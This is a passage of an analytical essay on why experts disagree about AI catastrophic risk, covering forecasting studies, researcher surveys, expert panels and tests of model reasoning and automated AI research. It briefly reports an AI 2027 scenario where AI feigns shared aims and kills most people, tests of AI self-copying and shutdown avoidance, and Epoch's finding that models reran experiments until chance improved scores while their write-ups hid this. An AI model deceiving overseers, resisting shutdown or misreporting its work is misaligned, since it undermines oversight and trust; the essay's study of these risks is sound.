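LeCun's claim about biological weapons is not among the disagreements because Yampolskiy's argument did not address it. Yet it is the easiest claim to test, by comparing how well beginners plan with and without a model's help. It has also become harder to defend. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their newest systems would help a beginner.

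### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran an "adversarial collaboration", a joint study in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk had to answer each other's arguments. Eleven were sceptical of AI catastrophe. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in the subject. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long worried about AI.

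Participants estimated the chance that AI would, by 2100, cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the median worried expert. By the end, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public having begun to take notice of AI after GPT-4 came out.

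Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change both sides' minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

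The groups agreed more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and worried experts 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. They differed mainly over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences came from different starting points. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Worried experts started from what happened to animals that met a cleverer species, such as the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

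Koçak and colleagues cite this study to support their finding that values matter little. The support is weak because the participants were estimating a probability, which gave their values few chances to show. The institute also chose people who strongly disagreed, so the medians describe these 22 participants, not experts in general. The participants made their estimates before nearly all the achievements that experts now argue about.

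### Whether doubters know the arguments

Field suspected that many experts doubt the danger because they have never studied it. He sent his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. 111 people responded, and 87 reached the final third of the questions. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were safety researchers.

Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI pursuing almost any goal will also seek things such as its own survival. In all, 37% knew at least a little about it, so Field's summary exaggerates in stating that only 21% had heard of it. Among those who knew much about "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

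Knowing about instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with thinking that people overstate the risks, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. People interested in safety may have been more willing to respond, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work.

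A small experiment in Field's survey tested the explanation more directly. Respondents were randomly assigned to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed, and the passages did not differ significantly in effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject barely changed their opinions either.

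Ignorance therefore explains at most a small part of the disagreement. Field also found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off, and others saw it as an agent that would resist being switched off. The two groups may be picturing different kinds of AI when they read the same argument.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

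Two widely read texts from April 2025 developed these two pictures in detail. *AI 2027*, by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that take over programming and then research at a leading American company and reach superintelligence within about a year. In one ending, which Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, companies race ahead, and the AI pretends to share human aims, fills the land with factories, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the leading company slows down and gets its systems under control.

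The year 2027 was the single most likely date in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, but the median forecasts were later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed story is useful even if that story is improbable.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that change would take place over decades because inventing methods, making products and adopting them each happen at their own pace. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis as a claim about cause. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to shape the result. They think this holds even if AI begins to improve itself, because many limits on its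 power lie outside the system and better design cannot remove them.

The forecasts lead to different policies. If one careless laboratory can end the world within a few years, governments must stop it in time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, want the whole industry to pause or slow sharply, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that outdoes human researchers (make it reliably pursue what people intend), and that China could probably steal the recipe for it. If harm instead comes through deployment, governments should strengthen the many places where it could occur. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and prefer it to keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such restriction depends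 on a single chokepoint, and that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher measures that work less well.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it. Each side's policy would do damage if the other side were right. Resilience would come too late to stop a fast-moving superintelligence, while tight restrictions on ordinary technology would give a lasting advantage to the few firms allowed to build it.

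Yet in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Asterisk published their joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November. Both sides agreed AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything the best humans can, and would stop being normal if it reached that point within a decade. Both thought AI would soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks but might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also supported openness from developers, independent audits, whistleblower protection, more expertise in government and no AI control of critical systems. They wanted governments to watch for any company that was rapidly improving its AI in secret.

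Their shared forecast that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science on its own held for about a year. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of two Millennium problems solved that year. In November 2025 the AI 2027 forecasters had given median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches the best humans at almost everything. A year later, after METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters behind the new update expected that an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The agreement on audits and openness has lasted better because it does not depend on those dates.

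### Whether sceptics dispute only speed and scale

Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments leave more of the opposing case intact than their supporters notice. The claims that AI will soon improve itself, become superintelligent and transform the world each combine a direction with a speed and a scale. Good sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and change more gradual, not that AI is heading in a different direction. Because none of these arguments is conclusive, Williams thinks both that sceptics must accept the other side may be right and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions.

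Among the leading sceptics, LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by a route other than large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could automate most mental work in the long run, but they argue that clinical trials, cautious customers and missing data will delay this.

Other arguments are about whether AI will speed research up or slow it down. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He suggests that if everyone consults the same few models, their ideas may become more alike and the slowdown may get worse. Automating research tasks could then hold research back. He admits that it is too early to tell, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is evidence against his view for now.

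A better objection concerns AI's effects on society. Williams cites a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that he got the technology remarkably right. But they say that his predictions about its social effects were not even in the right direction, and that he conceded this.

Williams's claims are about AI's power, which is a separate matter from its danger. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that AI will become far more capable and still disagree about whether it will then be safer or more dangerous. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, grants that thousands of AI agents now do productive work inside the leading companies, but he thinks the step from there to human extinction "feels very religious". Williams is largely right about capabilities, but a sceptic can accept his point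 and still reject the warners' main conclusion.

How fast AI transforms the economy also matters for policy. Over forty years, legislators can correct their mistakes as they go, but over two years, they may not have time to pass even one law.

### When the disagreement changes a decision

Someone who cannot tell which experts are right can still work out whether their disagreement matters. A precaution that would remove a risk completely is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss.

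The two groups in the adversarial collaboration ended with risk estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Both should accept any precaution that costs less than 0.12% of the loss it would prevent and refuse one that costs more than 20%. Their disagreement changes the decision only between those limits, but the upper limit is about 167 times the lower.

A government might try to resolve the disagreement by averaging the two estimates, but the arithmetic mean is 10.06%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.55%.

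| Cost as a share of the loss | Worried experts (20%) | Arithmetic mean (10.06%) | Geometric mean (1.55%) | Sceptics (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 1% | Act | Act | Act | Refuse |
| 5% | Act | Act | Refuse | Refuse |
| 15% | Act | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of the two groups has the right number and that each group is equally likely to have it. However, it barely changes with the sceptics' estimate. If they had said 0.012%, a tenth of their actual figure, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.5%. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks that both groups are reading the same evidence with errors that multiply, but it is too sensitive to low estimates, since a single answer of zero makes it zero. When a policy's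 cost is between 1.55% and 10.06% of the loss, the choice of average determines whether the policy is justified.

Real precautions remove only part of a risk, so the probability of disaster has to be multiplied by the share they remove. As an invented example, suppose a one-year pause in AI development would remove a tenth of the danger but delay medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of that year's roughly 60 million deaths. The delay would lose 6 million lives, or 0.075% of the 8 billion at stake. By the worried experts' estimate, the pause would save an expected 2% of the 8 billion, far more than the delay would lose. By the sceptics' estimate it would save 0.012%, far less. Both averages favour the pause, at about 1% and 0.15%, but they would give opposite answers if the pause removed only a hundredth of the danger.

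Low-cost measures can be justified without settling much of this disagreement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan argued in August 2026 that governments should start preparing even though it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how severe the risks are. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. That holds for a precaution costing less than 1% of the loss, which is justified at either probability, but one costing 5% is justified only at the higher probability.

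People can also disagree about the size of the loss. Counting only people now alive puts it at 8 billion lives. Including everyone who might be born later makes it many thousands of times larger, so almost any precaution seems worthwhile, even at the sceptics' probability of 0.12%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about the pause.

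## What it means to say that most experts agree

Like an average of expert estimates, the more common claim that experts agree depends on which experts are included. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a campaign statement of 18 November, opens with "Experts agree". To support that claim, someone has to decide who counts as an expert, find a list of them, get some of them to reply, word a question and choose a number to report. John Cook's 97% figure for climate science came from counting papers, while studies of agreement about AI have mostly counted people.

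*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes close to testing the Institute's claim. It reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviewees disagreed about when AI might start improving itself and how to govern it. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The sample is small, but it suggests that experts agree this is a serious danger and disagree about how close it is.

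### Two surveys that seem to conflict

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe its 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Newspapers widely reported that the survey showed researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed even more researchers and concluded that few of them were thinking about extinction.

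| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Population | Authors at five leading conferences and one journal | Authors of AI papers on a website for unpublished research |
| Invitations | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Usable replies | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | About $50 | None |
| Question | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
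| Headline | Half said 5% or more | 3% named existential risk |

Both headlines can be true, because the first question is about how likely something is and the second is about what worries people most. A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and is certain to fill elections with fake videos. She would answer 5% to the first question and may well name the videos in reply to the second. If every researcher answered this way, all of them would count towards AI Impacts' headline and none towards UCL's.

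Her answers are still a little odd. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and fake videos could hardly do as much harm. Perhaps she worries most about near-term harms that she can do something about. Or perhaps she wrote 5% to mean "unlikely" and would not stand by the number if pressed.

UCL's 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted 3,718 written answers. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she and her colleagues sorted them by hand because software did it badly. They put 3.4% of answers under existential risk, 4.0% under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under safety and 1.0% under disempowerment. They counted one respondent's comment that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" as a safety worry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that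 can do what people can across all kinds of tasks. The five categories add up to 12%, but the share of answers is somewhat lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Misuse and malicious use still worried more people, but the gap is much narrower than the headline suggests.

O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their question doesn't establish this, because someone who expects superintelligence within ten years may still worry most about what criminals or armies will do with it.

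### People who did not reply

With 2,778 replies, the margin of error from chance is only about two percentage points either way. The 85% of researchers who did not answer the AI Impacts survey are a much bigger source of doubt. The true share would be about 7.5% if none of them would have said 5% or more, and 92.5% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the result depends on the assumption that those who did not reply think like those who did.

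AI Impacts tried to make that assumption safer by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the subject of the survey only as the future of AI progress. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, reports in the organization's *FAQ* that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines cleverer than people, so people already alarmed about AI did not produce the figure. This comparison is less informative about researchers who did not reply because they find the subject silly. Grace has seen a few such cases, and an informal poll suggested that they might make up a tenth of those who did not reply.

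UCL's survey had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the replies they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. AI Impacts also criticises UCL for reporting no attempt to measure how respondents differed from non-respondents. UCL did survey a wider range of researchers, including scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

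### Loaded questions

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that some questions asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every AI researcher believes. He argued that once respondents have to assume this, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that many of them were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funders to pay for research on each risk instead. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone.

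Grace replied that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that it matters for the public to know this is false. Her group had also tested its wording. It first asked everyone how likely extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, were, assuming that machines would surpass people. At the end of the survey, it randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of another extinction question, none of which made that assumption. The median answer was 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the other. The result therefore does not depend on the assumption Dietterich objected to, although answering the first question may have influenced the later replies.

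However, the same test shows that people do not hold these estimates firmly. The version with the 10% median asked only about catastrophes that happen because people cannot control AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, for which the median was 5%. Different people answered the two versions, so the inconsistency is in the group's estimates, not in any one person's answers.

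*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a more extreme case. In a 2023 study by the Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X", with a list of familiar risks such as being struck by lightning to guide them. Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The respondents were members of the public. AI researchers are probably more consistent with small probabilities, but nobody has given them the same test.

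Answers to a sound question can still be misreported. The same critic objected mainly to how the Institute reported the answers to one question. The Institute had described several possible futures and asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled each one. The average answer for the rapid-progress future was 23%, which the Institute first presented as a 23% probability. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The Institute later corrected its report.

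Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects more broadly to percentages such as Evan Hubinger's, which she says sound scientific and lend authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Grace partly agrees and calls her respondents' figures rough estimates. But she argues that governments already act on guesses about the future whenever they choose to hurry or restrain a technology, and that thousands of fairly informed guesses are better than one official's unstated one. Her argument justifies asking the question, but not using 5% in a calculation that compares a pause with its cost.

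The choice of headline also mattered. In the same 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, so newspapers could just as accurately have reported that two thirds of AI researchers were optimistic. Nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### Dates

AI Impacts also asked when machines would overtake people. One random group of respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group gave 2116 as the date by which machines could do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should follow the first almost at once, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The form of the question also changed the date for tasks. Respondents who named the year when the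 chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Others gave the chance for a fixed year, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a date 34 years away.

Some of these forecasts have already failed. In 2023 the respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the six, but AI had solved two of these problems by the end of November 2026.

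The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer dates. In April and May 2026, in the eighth round of a panel survey that began in summer 2025, the Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

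The AI Futures Project's forecasters, by contrast, expect that companies will probably prefer AI to their entire human research staff in 2027. The two forecasts do not strictly conflict, because the panel's milestone requires AI to succeed in every such occupation, including the slowest to be automated, whereas the forecasters' milestone concerns only AI research. But people who expect automated research to lead quickly to the automation of everything else will find it hard to explain a twenty-year gap this way.

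The panel's record suggests that its dates may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder. Other forecasters have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention.

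### What researchers want done

Questions about policy are easier to answer than questions about dates or tiny probabilities, because researchers can state their preferences without predicting anything. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026), Sandle reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If those researchers are typical, support for a slowdown extends well beyond campaigners and a few well-known figures.

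The headline figure combines people who would like releases to come a little less often with people who want the laboratories closed. Many people also favour slowing if every company and country does it but oppose it if only their own does, so the result depends heavily on what the question said about rivals. The survey followed the break-ins by AI agents in the summer and Amodei and Altman's September calls for a slowdown. These events may well have changed minds, but only an earlier survey with the same question and a similar sample could confirm that.

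Earlier surveys on milder questions gave similar results. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 AAAI members, in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more hopeful than the public but shared its wish for more regulation. The AAAI figure should count for less than the Pew one, because hardly anyone objects to an acceptable balance of risks.

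### Who gets to be an expert

Each of these surveys had to decide who counted as an expert, and critics disputed the choices. AI Impacts invited people who had published in six machine-learning venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that it had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, whose researchers study discrimination and surveillance and might well have answered differently. The UCL researchers also engage in boundary-work, a term their own discipline coined. Tech Brew (2025) quotes their complaint that a few powerful people, some of them "self-proclaimed 'experts'", drown out the rest of the field.

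The UCL team also think their results support the idea that distance lends enchantment, so that people further from AI research are surer about it. That depends on who counts as close to the research. Most people who publish AI papers have never used an unreleased frontier model, and if closeness means having that access, the closest people are the staff of a few companies. In interviews by Field and colleagues, these staff were more inclined to expect explosive growth. They may be right because they see evidence that companies hide from outsiders, as METR's access to Anthropic suggests. Or they may resemble MacKenzie's users in the certainty trough, whose commitment to a programme makes them forget its weak points. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more.

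Surveys of company staff would help, but most of the available evidence is signatures. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) show that concern is common inside the companies, but because they were self-selected, they cannot show what share of staff are concerned. Karanam did find that industry researchers and academics named existential risk as their chief worry at about the same rate.

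Forecasters have the best claim to expertise on questions that will soon be settled, because someone has checked their earlier predictions. Nobody has such a record for events thirty years away. Economists and sociologists know more than programmers about how quickly firms adopt machines and who loses by it. Grace and colleagues partly concede this when they call their respondents experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of non-technical factors. The word "expert" can also be used very broadly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy specialists who would control frontier AI by 2035 and put part of the results under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing". These specialists know a good deal about treaties, but their views on how capable the models will be carry much less weight.

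The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects, and kept each group's answers separate. This seems the best way to run such a survey, because readers can see which opinions go with which kind of knowledge, and can give most weight to economists on wages and to AI researchers on what models will be able to do.

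### Two panels that read the evidence

A survey gives every reply the same weight, however little time the respondent has spent on the subject. Members of an assessment panel read the research and debate it before they report. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Britain's 2023 summit, is the better established of the two panel assessments of AI. Ninety-six experts contributed to its first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated an advisory panel, but the writers and their chair, Yoshua Bengio, had the final say over the text.

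The report describes disagreement in words. On loss of control, the 2025 edition said that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Readers learn the range of opinion but cannot tell whether half the field or a handful of professors holds a given view. The report makes no policy recommendations and covers only general-purpose AI, which leaves out most single-purpose systems, including much of the hiring and policing software that critics concerned with present harms write about.

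Any such report goes out of date quickly. The writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, which did far better than its predecessors on hard tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note about it, and his team has since published shorter updates between the yearly editions.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They include Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, whom a survey of conference authors would not have reached. The panel must give the UN a summary report each year,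 which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it cannot consider military uses of AI. It also writes shorter briefs, including one on AI agents and misalignment that *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites.

The UN panel draws on many fields, which makes it harder to dismiss as a group of machine-learning researchers. But when 40 people have to sign one summary, they will be tempted to settle on wording that nobody objects to, and a minority view can disappear. Courts address this by publishing dissenting opinions alongside the judgment, and either panel could do the same.

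People often describe these bodies as an "IPCC for AI". The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science drew on more than 14,000 papers, and its 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 reviewer comments. The volume grades its findings in fixed terms. Confidence in a finding rises with the quality of the evidence and the agreement among studies, while "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it difficult for them to disown it afterwards.

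The AI panels could adopt the IPCC's confidence grades immediately. The finding that AI agents can discover unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software would be rated high confidence, since there is plenty of evidence and little dispute. A claim that AI will escape human control within ten years would be rated low confidence, because the evidence is indirect and experts are divided. IPCC authors normally give a probability only when their confidence is high, so a panel that followed their rules would not publish a probability of extinction.

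Other parts of the IPCC model suit AI badly. The IPCC takes five to seven years over a full round of reports, and AI would have changed greatly in that time. Anyone can examine temperature records, but companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models. Line-by-line approval would let the American and Chinese governments bargain over findings about their own companies. The IPCC of the 2020s defends conclusions that scientists took decades to reach, while the panels on AI are closer to the IPCC of 1990, which said the warming so far might be largely natural.

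The IPCC's handling of sea level since the protests over its 2007 report may be the most useful precedent. Its 2021 report gave a likely range for 2100 and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres under very high emissions, because scientists understand some ice-sheet processes poorly. A panel on AI could treat loss of control the same way, by setting out what would have to happen first and which observations would make it more or less credible.

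## Why tests and incidents seldom end the dispute

The expert panels could list observations that would make a loss of control more or less credible, but experts would still have to agree on what each observation meant. The experimenters' regress makes that hard, because testers can usually tell they have prompted a model correctly only when it succeeds, so a failure may reflect poor prompting. Critics can doubt even a success, since the answers may have been in the model's training data.

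### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning models", language models that write out long working before they answer. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models did worse on the 2025 questions of an American school competition than on the 2024 ones, although people had found the 2025 questions easier. The models may have seen the older questions in training. The researchers used four puzzles instead, because they could make these harder one step at a time and check every move by computer.

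The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but began to fail at eight disks. Every reasoning model tested fell to nearly zero accuracy at some size. The models also wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more. They failed at about the same point even when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

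The models did even worse at River Crossing, where actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Claude went wrong at about the fourth move. The researchers suspected that the web contains few worked examples of this puzzle, which would mean models do well on what they have seen before.

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and later said he had posted the paper as a joke, but people who thought the models could reason took it seriously. He pointed out that nobody can get six or more pairs across in a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve an impossible puzzle. He also argued that the full list of moves for a large tower is too long for a model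 to write out, and that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When he asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all of them got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, but his argument that models failed Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of room is weaker. By his own corrected figure of ten tokens a move, a model with Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks, yet most failed before nine. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun with up to eight disks in which no answer ran out of room, so length was not the main cause there. For *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council asked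 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still stumbled at around eight disks. But when they used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model took 100 pairs across in a boat for four.

A small, steady error rate could explain most of these results. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time has less than a 0.005% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. The ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves and is about that long. The same model would finish the five-disk puzzle about 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle about 8% of the time, which on a graph looks much like a sudden collapse of reasoning. Knowing the method does not prevent slips, and a person writing out that many moves by hand would probably make some too. Asking for a few moves at a time does not reduce the total number of moves. Lawsen rejects this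 explanation because he thinks models notice their limits and adapt.

The two sides judged the test by what they already thought of the models. Gary Marcus, who had long argued that language models do not really reason, welcomed the paper and noted that an AI program had solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957. People who thought the models could reason looked for a fault in the test and found a real one in the boat puzzle. Neither side had to be dishonest. Six weeks after Apple's paper, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad. Few people went on arguing about Apple's measurements after that, though the olympiad result did not make them wrong.

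### Two measurements of AI doing AI research

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked in October 2026 whether a model working alone could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper that introduced the method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

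Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for that. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their notes indicated that this would inflate the results, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

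Owen and Bye then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. These also fell short, as did Fable 5 when given the full text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Someone who expects fast progress could ask whether the set-up gave any model a fair chance, since even a model given the answer failed. Lawsen raised the same question about Apple's river-crossing puzzle.

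A month later METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that the pace had doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

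| | Epoch AI, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a model alone match a recent human invention? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? |
| Who did the research | Models without human help | Anthropic's staff, using AI |
| Result | At best 15% of the human method's gain | About twice the earlier pace |
| Main weakness | Only one human invention to match | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

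The two results are compatible, because AI can speed up a team without being able to replace it. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents similar evidence from case studies in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

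METR's figure depends on choices that experts can reasonably dispute. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and found growth 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to tests. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

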